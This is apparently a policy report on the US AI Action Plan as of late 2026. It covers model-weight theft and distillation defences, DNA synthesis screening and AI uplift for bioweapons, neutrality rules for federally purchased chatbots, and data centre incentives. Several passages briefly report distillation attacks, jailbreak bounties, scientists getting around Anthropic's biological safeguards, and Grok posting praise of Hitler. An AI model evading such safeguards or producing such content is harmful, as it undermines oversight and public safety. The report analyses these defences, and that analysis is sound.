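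Anthropic had already begun to make its models' answers less useful to copiers. It shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and a smaller model paraphrases many of the comments that Fable 5 writes between steps of a task. When Anthropic trained other models on these transcripts, those models gained clearly less ability in programming and hacking, though the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

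Even good defences may miss conversations that a Chinese company buys from someone else, because the person who held them may have been an ordinary customer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, called this route hard to stop. China threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain its models.

### Whose loss is it?

Supporters of voluntary security can argue that a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has more reason than anyone to protect it. Developers have also tightened their security without a legal duty. OpenAI, for example, promised stronger network protections and regular security tests for its research systems after its system hacked Hugging Face. Strict rules would also slow research. Rosen, who wants better security, acknowledged that it would mean isolating systems from outside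 networks and limiting what employees can see, and that both could delay new models.

The case for rules is that a theft may harm the country far more than the company. The company keeps its model and may lose few sales, since American developers already restrict access from China. But the country could lose its military and economic lead, and the thief might pass a dangerous model on to others.

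Suppose that $500 million of extra security would cut the chance of a theft by five percentage points, and that a theft would cost the company $5 billion. The company should expect to save only $250 million, so it won't buy the security. If the theft would also cost the rest of the country $20 billion, the total expected saving is $1.25 billion, and the security is worth buying for the country as a whole. These figures are invented, but the company will underspend whenever it bears a small enough part of the loss.

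Competition makes this worse, and Anthropic's policy is evidence of this. The company once promised to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place. It now argues that some commitments, including one on RAND's security levels, make sense only if its rivals match them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends level 4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. When a company thinks a precaution is right but won't take it alone, there is a good case for a rule that binds everyone.

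Such a rule would not bind Chinese developers, so the delay still matters. CAISI estimated that one leading Chinese model was eight months behind the American ones. If a theft would erase that lead and better security would slow American developers by one month, the security preserves more lead than it uses up, on average, if it cuts the chance of a theft by more than about 12.5 percentage points. Harjas goes further, arguing that American developers shouldn't push ahead at all until they can keep out state hackers, because the theft of an automated AI researcher would leave them no lead to use for safety work.

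This calculation probably overstates what a single theft would achieve. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, and the thief needs many advanced chips to run them. But the thief could use a stolen model to speed up its own research, which would make the gain last longer.

On balance, there is a stronger case for a minimum standard than for relying on offers of help, although a standard would probably fail without that help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Congress could require developers to pass a test and let them decide how to pass it, which would slow research less than a long list of mandatory controls.

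A proper test would also settle much of the disagreement. NSA specialists with full access to a developer's systems could try to steal a dummy file the size of its best model, once as outside hackers and once with an employee's help. They would record how far they got, and the company would record the cost of closing the gaps and the delay to its research. A legal duty would add little if the main developers reached level 4 within a year or two of receiving free tests and classified warnings. If they stayed at level 3 and blamed their rivals, voluntary help would have failed for the reason its critics give.

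The government also needs to know about real thefts. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a spy could copy a model without triggering a report. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal legislation that would treat any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one had been hurt.

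## Should biological risk be checked at the model or at the DNA supplier?

The White House put its firmest biosecurity requirement on laboratories that buy synthetic DNA, and asked AI developers only to take part in testing. It justified both by the danger that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. Making a pathogen requires knowledge, which a model might supply, and physical material, which may come from a company that makes DNA to order. The government could check for misuse at either point, or at both.

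### What the plan asked for

The White House recommended three actions:

- Institutions with federal research funding must get DNA and RNA, and machines for making them, from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The government is to enforce this instead of accepting suppliers' own assurances.
- OSTP is to bring suppliers and agencies together to create a way of sharing data on customers who may be fraudulent or malicious.
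- CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions are to build national security evaluations of AI and keep them up to date.

The item on evaluations repeats word for word an item on the previous page about testing models in general. It doesn't mention developers. Their only part in the plan's biosecurity work comes from the separate invitation to have their models tested.

Even DNA suppliers have no direct duty under the plan. A supplier may refuse to screen, but it then loses its federally funded customers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that these customers make up roughly three-quarters of the American market.

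### How screening works and where it fails

DNA and RNA are chains of small units called nucleotides, and their order is the sequence. A researcher sends a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it to the researcher. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains that some viruses can be completely rebuilt this way. Scientists in New York State showed this in 2002 by making poliovirus without starting from live virus.

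The supplier's software compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff review the order and ask what the customer wants the material for. They don't refuse automatically, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how falling DNA prices left suppliers with less to spend on the experts who investigate false alarms when screening orders. Free screening software now exists, but suppliers still need those experts.

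Short sequences are especially hard to screen because they more often match harmless organisms by chance. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a 78-unit piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. The order showed how little some suppliers checked, although the reporter was far from having a virus, since the whole genome has about 185,000 units.

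A customer turned away by one supplier can also try another. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders from different companies, according to Epstein and colleagues. The data-sharing item in the 2025 plan is much the same idea.

AI has added a newer weakness to DNA screening. It can change many parts of a protein while preserving its function, and the DNA that encodes the new version may no longer resemble anything on a screening list. Wittmann and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used open-source design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening tools. The tools missed many variants at first, but after updates they caught on average about 97% of those most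 likely to still work.

The study shows that suppliers can repair their screening tools once someone finds a flaw, but it was entirely computational, so it doesn't show how many of the variants would have been harmful. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will miss AI-generated agents over time. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, favour standards based on what a screening tool can detect rather than on a fixed list.

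### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

Screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. The Biden administration tied it to federal research funding in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

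The White House published the AI Action Plan 11 days before that deadline, which it then missed by 15 months. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still could not determine whether a replacement policy existed. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Same, including those who receive the money through another institution |
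| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| How a supplier qualifies | Mainly by its own statement | Uses a screening service that NIST has verified, and checks its customers |
| Machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Checks on who buys them | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
| Timetable | Two stages, April 2025 and October 2026 | In stages, with full force in October 2027 |

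The old system's weakness was that suppliers vouched for their own compliance. Eurofins Genomics, for example, "self-attests" on its website that it complies (*US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*). Suppliers could also choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Under the new policy, NIST will write the standards and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The health and agriculture departments will keep a public list of suppliers that qualify, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

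The penalties fall mostly on the buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* also notes that the policy links compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

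This is real enforcement, and it carries out the plan's main biosecurity request. The delay was still a setback, because the 2024 framework would have lowered the screening length to 50 nucleotides in October 2026, and the new policy won't be in full force until a year later.

Progress on data sharing is less clear. Screeners must now report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, which may help investigators connect orders from several suppliers. But this requirement does not by itself let one supplier warn another about a customer before the next order ships.

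### Who is still outside the rules

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also worries that someone could assemble a dangerous sequence from pieces too short for the policy to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules for DNA-making machines apply only to new ones, and that there are other ways to alter a pathogen's DNA. Both comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*.

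NIST may also lack the money to do its part. Its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and according to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the funding would come.

The policy's direct reach abroad is modest. Mehta and Hopkins report that American buyers make about 30% to 40% of the world's purchases. If federally funded customers account for three-quarters of that spending, the policy covers roughly 23% to 30% of the world market. Foreign suppliers may start screening all their customers to keep the federally funded ones, and some large Chinese companies, including BGI, already say they screen. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

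Only Congress can close most of the domestic gap. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require screening across the whole American market. According to Congress Docket, the Commerce Department would have to issue binding rules within a year of enactment. The House has its own bipartisan bill. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the combined version early in the Congress that begins in January 2027, so binding rules are unlikely before 2028. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced screening bills, and the European Union is considering fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue.

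The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Dean Ball, the AI plan's main drafter, and executives of several DNA companies also signed. The letter's full text is in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

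Signing put very little burden on the AI companies, because the duty would fall on another industry. The DNA companies' support is better evidence that the rule is workable, although those that already screen would also benefit if their rivals had to pay for screening.

### How much do models help a novice?

The signatories called the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed", and studies from 2025 and 2026 support that description. Models look most dangerous in tests of knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

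Models also help people with written work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, with an uncertainty of about 13 percentage points either way for each group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those without. About 90% of the novices with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

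Laboratory work gave a different result. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without, a difference of about one person.

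So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that a chatbot in mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists. Sceptics have long argued that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. But the trial doesn't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help, what a trained biologist could do with a model, or what might happen if automated laboratories took over more of the manual work.

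### The safeguards developers chose

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards before this evidence was available. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training. It added filters that check requests and answers in real time for dangerous biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear content. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution. It used one automated monitor to detect conversations about biology and another to judge whether the answers were dangerous.

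These steps went well beyond what the plan requested. OpenAI has since offered up to $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that generally defeats ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards and regional restrictions, though it did not accuse them of intending harm. The case shows how hard it is to set the filters, which must be strict enough to stop a weapon-maker but not so strict that biologists have a reason to look for ways around them.

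No federal law requires these safeguards, so a developer can weaken them if they annoy customers. They also offer little protection in open-weight models, because users can remove them.

### Why many experts want both

A check at the supplier works whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, a modified open one or a textbook. It is also useful even if models turn out to help novices very little, which is why people who disagree about AI could sign the same letter.

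A developer can see someone asking how to hurt people, sometimes long before that person tries to buy anything, while a DNA supplier sees only an order and what the customer says about it. Filters on a model can also block help with growing or spreading a pathogen taken from nature, which involves no DNA order.

How much a second check adds depends on whether the same people can evade both. Suppose, for illustration, that model safeguards and DNA screening would each stop 80% of would-be attackers on their own. If the two checks fail independently, 4% of attackers get past both. If everyone who defeats the safeguards can also defeat the screening, 20% do, and the second check adds nothing. The independent case seems closer to the truth, because getting around a chatbot's safeguards and deceiving a DNA company take rather different skills.

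Biosecurity groups asked for both checks before the plan came out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wanted the government to test models for biological risks and keep the 2024 screening framework, and NTI's *Public Comment Response to RFI* also paired AI safety with screening. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for a layered defence. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require developers to test for catastrophic biological risks and answer to a government agency, and it includes measures to help society withstand an attack.

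The plan included both checks but made only DNA screening compulsory. Starting there was reasonable because screening is easier to define and has been practiced for decades. Those reasons are weaker grounds for keeping model safeguards voluntary as the models improve. By the time the screening policy is fully in force, the evidence from mid-2025 will be more than two years old.

Specialised biological design tools are a harder case, because they learn from genetic data rather than ordinary text and may come from universities instead of frontier developers. In September 2025, researchers reported using one to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The tool's developers had voluntarily left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

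CSIS wants CAISI to evaluate such tools. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research mostly does not regulate purely computational work, and the screening policy applies to DNA suppliers and their customers. A federally funded researcher can therefore design a new virus on a computer without a federal safety check. The first check usually comes when the researcher orders the DNA.

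## Can federal purchasing shape how models answer?

The White House used federal money to set rules for what language models say about politics, as it did for laboratories that buy DNA. The plan recommended that agencies contract only with developers whose models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". Trump put this into effect the same day with Executive Order 14319. By October 2026, the government's central purchasing agency had removed most of the order's language about ideology from its contract terms.

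### The order

Trump argued that some developers had put social agendas ahead of accuracy. His main example was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in the pictures it generated. He didn't name the model, but the description fits Google's Gemini. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after similar complaints. David Sacks had said the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*.

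The order sets out two Unbiased AI Principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developer must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

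Trump also told the budget office to let companies satisfy the last exception by disclosure. A developer could publish its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. Disclosure would not obviously excuse a model that manipulated its answers, but it gives a developer some room to make debatable choices openly.

If an agency ends a contract because a company broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the company must pay the decommissioning costs. Trump did not define those costs, which might include moving staff and records to another model.

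### What the budget office asked for

Budget director Russell Vought issued the guidance as memorandum M-26-04, three weeks after its deadline of 20 November 2025 (Vought, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). He exempted national security systems, such as those that run weapons or handle intelligence, though he encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The exemption covers systems rather than whole departments, so a chatbot for routine office work at the Pentagon still has to comply. Agencies need not apply the memorandum to models they get under a free open-source licence, but they should check these models before use.

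Agencies must ask every company selling them a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks (often called a model card or system card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this for their ordinary customers.

An agency planning a more sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public, may also request system prompts, descriptions of content filters, results of tests for political bias and details of any training done abroad. It can ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of other governments, including American states, as Kraus (2025) noted in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*. Trump signed his order against state AI laws on the day OMB released the guidance.

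Vought told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. He also said that neutrality matters more for some products than others. For example, he said truthfulness is likely to be more relevant for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

The rules applied immediately to new purchases. Where practicable, agencies should amend existing contracts before extending them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it. It is mostly a disclosure rule, as the title of Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) suggests.

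### An example: selling a chatbot to the Energy Department

Suppose a developer wants to sell the Energy Department a chatbot that answers the public's questions about energy. The department published its contract clause on 8 May 2026, about two months after the deadline, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

Before buying, the department assesses the chatbot's likely effects on matters such as privacy and civil rights. The developer supplies documents like those on Vought's list, along with a plan for finding and reducing bias. The developer must also say where the chatbot is less reliable and warn users about this.

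The chatbot's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. If a user asks whether the government should subsidise nuclear power, the chatbot can explain the arguments but shouldn't promote one side. If the user asks for a speech in favour of subsidies, it may write one.

The developer has to test for bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible. It might ask the chatbot for the best case for subsidising wind farms, then for the best case against. Three confident paragraphs on one side and a short answer full of warnings on the other would be evidence of bias. The department also wants tests with ambiguous questions, which can show whether a model picks a side when the evidence favours neither. The developer must recheck compliance every year and give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality.

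If the department finds a serious breach, it can send a written notice and set a deadline for a fix at the developer's expense. After that it can withhold payment, switch off some functions or end the contract. It can also record the failure in the developer's performance evaluations, which may hurt its chances of winning other federal work.

The clause departs from Trump's order in three ways. It doesn't mention decommissioning costs, although Trump wanted that charge in every new contract for a language model. It also requires neutral default behaviour and doesn't let the developer meet part of that requirement through disclosure. And it doesn't yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories, because the department found it too hard to decide how the rules should apply to research.

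### How the main contract clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies use, so its wording matters more than any one department's. It published the first draft of an AI clause in March 2026, after a dispute over the Pentagon's terms of use that Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The dispute showed how much pressure a large customer can apply.

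That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went beyond political neutrality. It would have barred a model from refusing a request because of the developer's own discretionary policies. A company that didn't want its model used for surveillance, for example, might have had to allow it. In June, GSA dropped this ban (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026) but made the neutrality rule stricter. It then weakened that rule in the version it issued in late September (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

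| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Ensure compliance | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideological neutrality | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI | Same, without naming DEI | Mostly removed |
| Government tests | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | Same, but it must disclose them if it penalises a contractor for bias | Still allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
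| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Cap set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

Between the second and third versions, GSA received more than 75 comments. Many commenters objected that the rule put responsibility on the wrong company. A federal contractor often builds its service on another company's model, and it can't retrain that model or inspect how the developer made it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that such contractors generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

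Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the final version with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually. But if GSA asks, contractors must still provide documents on the Unbiased AI Principles, including how they test for compliance.

The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of standing contracts on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). By early December, agencies had had little time to find a violation, wait for a fix and end a contract. Outsiders may also find enforcement hard to track, because agencies can send their test results and warnings to contractors privately.

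The financial penalties may be small too. For a $2 million order, the cap on decommissioning costs would be $500,000. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, and withholding payment on a deal like that would put no pressure on the developer. A developer is more likely to worry about losing access to government users and the larger contracts that might follow.

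### The NIST framework

Alongside its purchasing rule, the plan called for NIST to remove references to subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to AI risks. The 2023 edition, for instance, advises organisations to prioritise workforce DEI when they manage AI risks.

It is unclear whether NIST has made these changes. GSA's March 2026 draft and the Energy Department's May letter both relied on the framework without mentioning a revised edition, so the old one may still have been in use that spring.

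The revision might change less than the ACLU feared. The Energy Department requires contractors to test for demographic as well as ideological bias, so a developer that sells to it has a contractual reason to check whether its model treats groups of people differently, regardless of what NIST deletes.

### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Most studies from 2024 and 2025 found that leading models leaned left, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the method. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, David Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models 11 political questionnaires, and most results placed the models left of centre. Few people at a federal agency will ask a chatbot to fill in such a questionnaire. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) also found that models gave different answers when they could reply in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

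Another method is to ask readers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant.

This is good evidence that the problem isn't only in the minds of conservative users. But an answer can seem slanted and still be accurate. A model that correctly says human activity is warming the planet may strike some readers as partisan, but softening the answer to please them would break the truth-seeking principle.

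To test for political bias, developers have mostly used prompts written from opposing political positions. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with one of its own models as the main grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, especially when one of the competitors designed the test. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure is so low partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

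Both companies published their results after Trump's order and before the budget office's guidance. They may have wanted to reassure federal buyers, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has other reasons to avoid seeming partisan.

These tests can measure whether a model treats two requests alike, but someone has to decide which requests deserve equal treatment. A fair model should probably make equally good cases for higher and lower taxes, but it shouldn't argue as confidently that vaccines cause autism as that they don't. Reasonable people will disagree about whether some questions are open, such as how to describe the effects of immigration on wages. An agency can write a useful test of political bias, but its choice of questions will always involve some political judgment.

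### A buyer's terms or pressure on speech?

Supporters of the order argue that the government is a customer and may decide what it buys. Agencies use chatbots to draft letters and answer the public, and taxpayers of every party pay for them. An agency wouldn't hire a press officer who added campaign slogans to its announcements.

The Supreme Court has often given the government wide freedom over what it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it upheld a rule that stopped federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it let a federal agency consider "decency" when awarding arts grants, and accepted vaguer language than it would in a criminal law. These cases suggest that vague terms such as "ideological dogmas" would not be enough to invalidate the order.

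Critics reply that the order affects people who have nothing to do with the government. Training a frontier model is so expensive that companies rarely make a separate one for federal agencies. If a developer trains its model to satisfy a contracting officer, students and journalists get the same model. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it reached beyond the funded programme to the groups' own speech. The court also ruled in 1996 that a local government generally can't end a contract to punish a contractor for its political speech.

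The order's wording supports the critics' case. Trump required agencies to buy only models "developed" according to the principles, which could affect how companies train models that everyone uses. He also named DEI as a dogma but gave no example from the political right, so a court might see the rule as viewpoint discrimination.

The contract clauses are easier to defend. The Energy Department's applies only to systems a company provides under the contract, and GSA's final version doesn't mention DEI. A developer can often comply by changing the system prompt and filters for its federal customers without changing the public version. Such changes can have large effects. When xAI's Grok posted praise of Hitler in July 2025, the company blamed the bot's instructions rather than the underlying model. Westwood and colleagues' study also suggests that a simple instruction can reduce slant.

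A company might still prefer to offer one cautious product instead of two versions, particularly if it fears the administration. GSA also asks contractors to make reasonable efforts when they "train" a model, as well as when they configure it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political abuse than the drafts did, but still left some.

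A court would also have to decide whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether that would still hold if a company left such choices to an AI. Developers have a fairly strong claim to this protection when they train a model to follow a written set of values, but a weaker one when nobody at the company intended the answer.

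Researchers could test the critics' factual claim by giving the same prompt pairs to the federal and public versions of a model, before and after its developer accepts the new terms. If only the federal version changed, the government would look much like any other demanding customer. If both changed in the same direction, the critics would have a stronger case, though researchers would still need to rule out other causes, such as complaints from ordinary users. Comparing the results with those of developers that don't sell to the government would help them do that.

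For now, the supporters have the better argument about the basic power to set terms for federal chatbots, but the critics are more persuasive about how officials could misuse it. GSA could address much of the criticism by publishing its test questions and scoring rules after each round. Companies could then see what they had failed, and the public could judge whether GSA was testing for accuracy or for agreement with the administration.

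## What did developers gain and owe under the data centre order?

In Executive Order 14318, President Trump offered data centres finance, faster permits and federal land, but he didn't ask the companies that benefit to secure their models or let CAISI test them. On the same day, he did set terms for how chatbots bought by the government should answer. By December 2026 federal agencies had chosen companies to build on several large sites, but most of the computing power was still years away.

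### What the order offers

The order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work such as training or running models. One hundred megawatts is enough for about 75,000 homes, by the rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The Federal Register text also sets a $500 million investment threshold, but a data centre can qualify on its power demand alone. The investment threshold matters more for projects that supply data centres, such as power plants, transmission lines and chip factories. The order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power but not wind or solar.

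A qualifying project could get five kinds of help:

- Money: the Commerce Department is to start a programme that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. Trump did not set a budget for it.
- Less environmental review: the National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study the effects of their own major decisions. Agencies are to exempt more kinds of routine action. They are also to presume that federal aid below half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a review, so a $2 billion data centre could take a $900 million federal loan without one for the loan itself.
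- A faster permit track: under a 2015 law known as FAST-41, a federal council coordinates the agencies and publishes a timetable for each project.
- Broader permits: the Army is to consider a single nationwide permit for building in wetlands and streams. Wildlife agencies are to review ten years of common construction work together instead of project by project.
- Land: the Interior and Energy departments are to offer sites, and the Defense Department is to lease land on military bases through competitions.

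The plan went further on wetlands. If the Army adopted a nationwide permit, the White House wanted companies to be able to build under it without first notifying the government.

### Foreign equipment and the grid

The plan's main condition was that AI computing systems be built on American products, and that the energy and telecoms networks behind them be free of foreign adversaries' information technology. But Trump left this ban out of the order, which refers only in general terms to protecting national security. The ban would also be hard to comply with, since American data centres rely on key components made in China.

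The White House wanted to keep existing power plants open for longer, upgrade transmission lines and more quickly connect plants that can run on demand. It also wanted to change power markets so that investors build what the grid needs. Two of its ideas could directly affect data centre operators, who might run backup generators or cut their own power use when the grid is short. An AI company could cut its use by pausing a training run for a few hours, though expensive chips would then sit idle. The plan calls for affordable power but does not specify who should pay for the upgrades.

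### Who gets the benefits

Most of the order's help goes first to the companies that build data centres or power plants, which are often not frontier developers. Google and Meta build many of their own data centres and could use the order directly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so they benefit mainly by getting more of it sooner.

The largest project is a 10-gigawatt campus that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, plans to build at the former Portsmouth uranium plant, just south of Piketon, Ohio. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of it for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres. The chipmaker Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support, and the data centres will use its hardware.

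At another former uranium plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield will develop the data centre and NextEra Energy will own the power plant. ABC News listed no frontier developer among the partners.

### What agencies had delivered by December 2026

White House officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Within about a year, the Energy Department had chosen companies for three sites and the Army for two.

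| Site | Company | Planned size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth plant, near Piketon, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 gigawatts | Announced March 2026; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Company chosen July 2026; completion due in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 2 gigawatts of on-site power | Company chosen July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
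| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | About $2 billion, 1,384 acres | Exclusive talks from March 2026; opening due by September 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | About $2 billion, 1,201 acres | Exclusive talks from March 2026; opening due by September 2029 |
| Nine more Army bases | None yet | Varies | Bids due by 18 January 2027 |

The details on Savannah River come from World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), and those on Fort Bliss and Dugway come from 李's *以土地换算力*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The Air Force has also sought developers for at least eight bases.

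Some of this might have happened without the order. The Energy Department published its list of 16 possible sites in April 2025, three months before the order, and President Biden had already told it to look for them. Not every site succeeded. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that in August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had invited for Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

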